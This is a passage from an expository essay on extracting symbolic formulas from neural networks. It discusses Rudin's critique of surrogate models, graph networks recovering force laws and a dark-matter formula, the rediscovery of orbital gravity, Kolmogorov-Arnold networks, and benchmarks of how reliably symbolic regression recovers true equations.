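A surrogate can also suggest a fault that the model doesn't have. Rudin's example is COMPAS, the program that predicts rearrest. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age nonlinearly, in a way the simple model could not fit. If so, COMPAS may depend on race only through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

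Rules or a formula can match a network on every test case and still disagree with it on other cases. For example, a tree that splits on elevation might make the same predictions at every surveyed site as a network that uses temperature, but different predictions in a warmer climate.

### When the formula replaces the network

Rudin's objection is strongest where the opaque model stays in use, as in a hospital or a court, but a scientist may be able to discard the model. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* discusses an older distinction between extracting rules to explain a network and using a network to find good rules. In the second case, the network is only an intermediate step, and the accuracy of the rules matters most.

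Such a scientist hopes for an explanation that makes the network unnecessary. Imperfect fidelity also matters less, because a formula that differs from the network may differ where the network is wrong. The scientist can test the formula on new measurements, like any other hypothesis.

Under this reply, Rudin gets much of what she wants, since the scientist ends up with a readable model and no black box. She could still ask why the scientist did not fit a formula directly to the data. The best answer comes from physics, where a direct search for a formula can fail because there are too many inputs.

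### Force laws from a graph network

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of an outcome that depends on two unknown functions, one inside the other. A search that has to consider a billion candidates for each function faces 10¹⁸ combinations. If a network first learns the two functions as separate parts, the search can handle them one at a time and consider only two billion candidates.

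They used a graph network, which is a neural network for sets of interacting objects. For every pair of particles, one small network computes a list of numbers called a message. The program adds up the messages that reach a particle, and a second small network converts the total into the particle's acceleration. The program uses the same two networks for all the particles.

This arrangement resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which forces act between pairs of particles and add up. But the messages need not be forces, because a network can spread the force over the 100 numbers in each message in arbitrarily complicated ways. Cranmer and colleagues therefore tried limiting each message to as many numbers as the space has dimensions, two or three. They also tried keeping all 100 and adding a penalty on their size, which pushes most of them to zero.

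A short argument shows why a small message should work. Ignore mass, and let g be the function that converts a summed message into a force. If the network is right for any number of neighbours, it is right for one neighbour with message m1, for another with message m2, and for both together. Forces add up, so

g(m1) + g(m2) = g(m1 + m2).

A continuous function with this property is linear. If the message also has as many components as the force, g can normally be reversed, so each message is a linear transformation of the true force, such as a rotated or stretched copy.

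The researchers simulated four or eight particles under known laws and trained graph networks to predict the accelerations. From each trained network they took the message component that varied most, recorded 5,000 examples, and used genetic programming to find a formula for it. For a force that weakens with the square of the distance, the search produced a list of formulas of increasing length. One with Δy/r² had an average error of 914. A slightly longer one, −142·m2·Δy/r³, had an error of 160, and a longer version with both directions had an error of 18. These longer formulas are inverse-square laws, because Δy/r gives the direction and the remaining 1/r² gives the strength.

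Cranmer and colleagues tested four laws (springs, electric charges, and attractions that weaken as 1/r and as 1/r²), each in two and three dimensions. The search recovered the law in all eight cases when the message was limited to two or three numbers. It recovered six with the penalty, failing on the charges, and none when the message had 100 unrestricted numbers.

The unrestricted networks predicted about as well as the others. For springs in two dimensions, their test error was 0.047, compared with 0.046 for the networks with short messages, so a scientist could not have told from the predictions which network contained a recoverable law. The formulas were more informative. In one from an unrestricted network, the strength of the force depended on whether the other particle was above or below, which a physicist would immediately distrust.

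When the researchers ran the search directly on all the particles' positions, without a network, it found only meaningless formulas that fitted poorly, which is the evidence that the network was needed.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is. Their data came from a simulated universe with 215,854 halos. Only one of the 100 message components turned out to vary appreciably, and the search produced this formula for the excess density δ of halo i:

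δ_i = C1 + e_i / (C2 + C3·M_i), where e_i = Σ_j (C4 + M_j) / (C5 + (C6·r_ij)^C7).

M is a halo's mass, r_ij is the distance to neighbour j, and the seven constants come from fitting. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists designed by hand.

The hand-designed formula adds up the mass within 20 units of distance. The new formula looks different, but in effect it also uses a fixed radius, which is fitted to the data. Because its fitted exponent, C7, is 20.3, a neighbour's influence is almost constant up to a certain distance and then falls sharply. At 1.5 times the distance at which the influence has halved, less than a three-thousandth of it is left.

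The two formulas also differ in how the halo's own mass affects the prediction. For the same surroundings, the new formula predicts a lower density for a heavier halo, while the old one predicts a slightly higher density. Cranmer and colleagues left the detailed interpretation for later, but cosmologists can already see from the formulas which points to debate.

They also repeated the work without the densest fifth of the halos, and the search found the same form of equation. On the halos used for training, the network had an average error of 0.063 and the formula 0.081. On the withheld dense halos, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's only to 0.089. By Rudin's standard, the formula is an unfaithful explanation of the network, but it predicted the dense halos better. Both sets of halos came from the same simulation, so the formula still has to be tested on real observations.

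### Recovering the law of gravity

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the approach to our solar system. They took the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and validated it on the last three. Instead of supplying the masses, they gave each body one adjustable number and fitted it during training along with the network's weights.

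The researchers then used PySR to find a formula for the part of the network that computed the force between two bodies. Newton's law of gravity had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity among more than 100 million candidates.

The masses the network learned were wrong by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the network's force function with the formula and refitted the masses, the average error fell to 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Venus, which has no moon whose orbit would reveal its mass. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions began to drift after several months.

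Lemos and colleagues are frank about how much physics they built in. They assumed that:

- one function gives the force between every pair of bodies, and the forces on a body add up;
- the forces between two bodies are equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law;
- a body's acceleration is the total force divided by a single number belonging to that body, which is his second law;
- only relative positions matter, and rotating the whole system changes nothing.

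They imposed the last point partly by rotating the training data at random. They still had to find how the force depends on the two masses and the distance.

The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits had no component that had to act as a force, no number reserved for a mass, and no guarantee that the same law applied to every pair of bodies. They had to fine-tune it before it produced forces at all, whereas Lemos and colleagues knew which part of their network computed the force. The network that Lemos and colleagues designed also used the same function for all 465 pairs of bodies, so data from every pair helped to determine that function.

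The source of the data is another reason for caution. Lemos and colleagues call the positions they took from NASA's HORIZONS system observations, but HORIZONS calculates positions from a gravitational model fitted to measurements. The data therefore already contained the inverse-square law, in a cleaner form than telescope measurements would have. The experiment is good evidence that the method can recover a law from orbits, but weaker evidence that it could have found one from raw observations.

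### Networks made of curves

Particles and planets divide naturally into pairs, but few lakes or forests do. A more general design is the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN. An ordinary network learns weights and bends every weighted sum in the same fixed way. A KAN learns a separate curve for each connection and adds the results. It takes its name from a theorem that any continuous function on a bounded region can be built from addition and functions of one variable:

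f(x1, …, xn) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) ).

An additive model adds up one curve per input. A KAN passes that sum through another curve, so it can represent the mismatch between the insect and its food plant, which an additive model cannot. For this mismatch, the inner curves are the lines x1 and −x2, and the outer curve is a V. A reader who saw plots of all three could work out that the network computes |x1 − x2|.

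Software obtains a formula by comparing each learned curve with a library of familiar functions and substituting the best fit. In *KAN (2024)*, which introduced the design, a network pruned to one hidden unit learned to compute x/y as exp(log x − log y). A reader had to recognise division in two logarithms and an exponential, so the operation a KAN performs can be hard to identify even when each of its functions is simple.

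Scientists have begun to use KANs in several fields. *LabelKAN (2026)* applies them to bird communities and notes that KANs tend to be slower to train than ordinary networks but more compact. *An Interpretable AI Framework to Disentangle Self-Interacting and Cold Dark Matter (2025)* applies them to galaxy clusters and replaces the learned curves with formulas, all of which fitted with an R² above 0.99.

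A close fit to every curve does not guarantee a close fit overall, because later layers can magnify small mismatches. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, therefore test each substitution inside the network, retrain briefly, and choose the one that most improves the whole network's predictions. In the best case, this reduced the median test error by 99.8%.

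### How often is the formula right?

To measure how often a method finds the true formula, researchers need problems whose formulas they already know. *KAN-SR* (Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez, 2025) uses equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, graded as easy, medium and hard. Its method adds units that multiply their inputs, and it looks for simplifications before fitting any curves. One test shifts two inputs by the same amount. If the prediction stays the same, only the difference between the inputs matters. In the insect example, the method would then replace the two dates with x1 − x2, leaving a single curve to identify.

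The table gives the share of equations that KAN-SR recovered when the researchers added noise to the outcomes. The noise level is a percentage of the outcome's typical size (its root mean square).

| Noise | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 60.0% | 12.0% |
| 0.1% | 80.0% | 45.0% | 8.0% |
| 1% | 76.7% | 45.0% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 53.3% | 25.0% | 4.0% |

Without noise, PySR recovered 60%, 30% and 4% of the same three groups. When the data also contained irrelevant inputs, KAN-SR still recovered 86.7% of the easy equations and PySR only 20%. The comparison may favour KAN-SR somewhat, because the PySR figures came from an earlier benchmark, while Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez tuned their penalties for complicated functions during the experiments. Field data would be harder for both methods, since 10% noise is low for ecology and the data may not include all the true inputs.

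A formula can also be derived from an ordinary trained network. In *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression*, Morales and Sheppard (2025) vary one input of a network at a time while holding the others at several different sets of values. A transformer generates a possible form for each input's effect, an evolutionary search combines these forms, and a last step fits the constants to the original data. On 13 invented equations without noise, the method found the right form in all ten runs of each. Outside the range of the training data, all 13 formulas were far more accurate than the networks.

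Morales and Sheppard tested their transformer on 78 of the Feynman equations, leaving out equations it could not express, and its average recovery rate was about 61%. It failed to recover Newton's law of gravity, written in terms of the coordinates of two bodies. Each coordinate varied over a range of width 1, which was too narrow to show the shape of the relation. The only method that had recovered the law from these data also received the units of every variable.

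Noise can lead the method to a wrong formula that still predicts well. With 5% noise, it found a logarithm inside a square root where the true equation had only the logarithm, and the mean squared error outside the training range was just 0.008.

The network may also contribute nothing to the formula. *Neural Symbolic Regression Using Deep Learning and Sparse Modeling* (Ravi Kumar U and Sumitra S, 2026) describes a network that smooths noisy data before a second step selects a few terms for the formula. But the paper's equation for the second step fits the terms to the original outcomes. If the program does the same, the network's smoothing has no effect on which terms are selected. A scientist can check whether the network contributes in any such method by running the second step alone, as Cranmer and colleagues did.

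Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez also simulated 12 runs of a fermentation, in which microbes (X) grow on a substrate (S), and added 2% noise. The true growth rate was

30.87·X·S / ((X + 121.87)(S + 105.4)),

and KAN-SR returned

0.25·X·S / (S + 103.51).

The second formula lacks the term that slows growth when the microbes become crowded. Its predictions still agreed closely with the test runs, because the microbes never became very crowded. Each run started with at most 0.4 grams of microbes per litre and enough substrate to add about 6.3 more. At the resulting maximum of 6.7 grams per litre, crowding slows growth by only 5%, so the data contained little sign of it. At 122 grams per litre, crowding would halve the growth rate, and the formula would predict twice the true value. A biologist who reads the formula can see that it has no crowding term and can grow a denser culture to find out whether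 it needs one.
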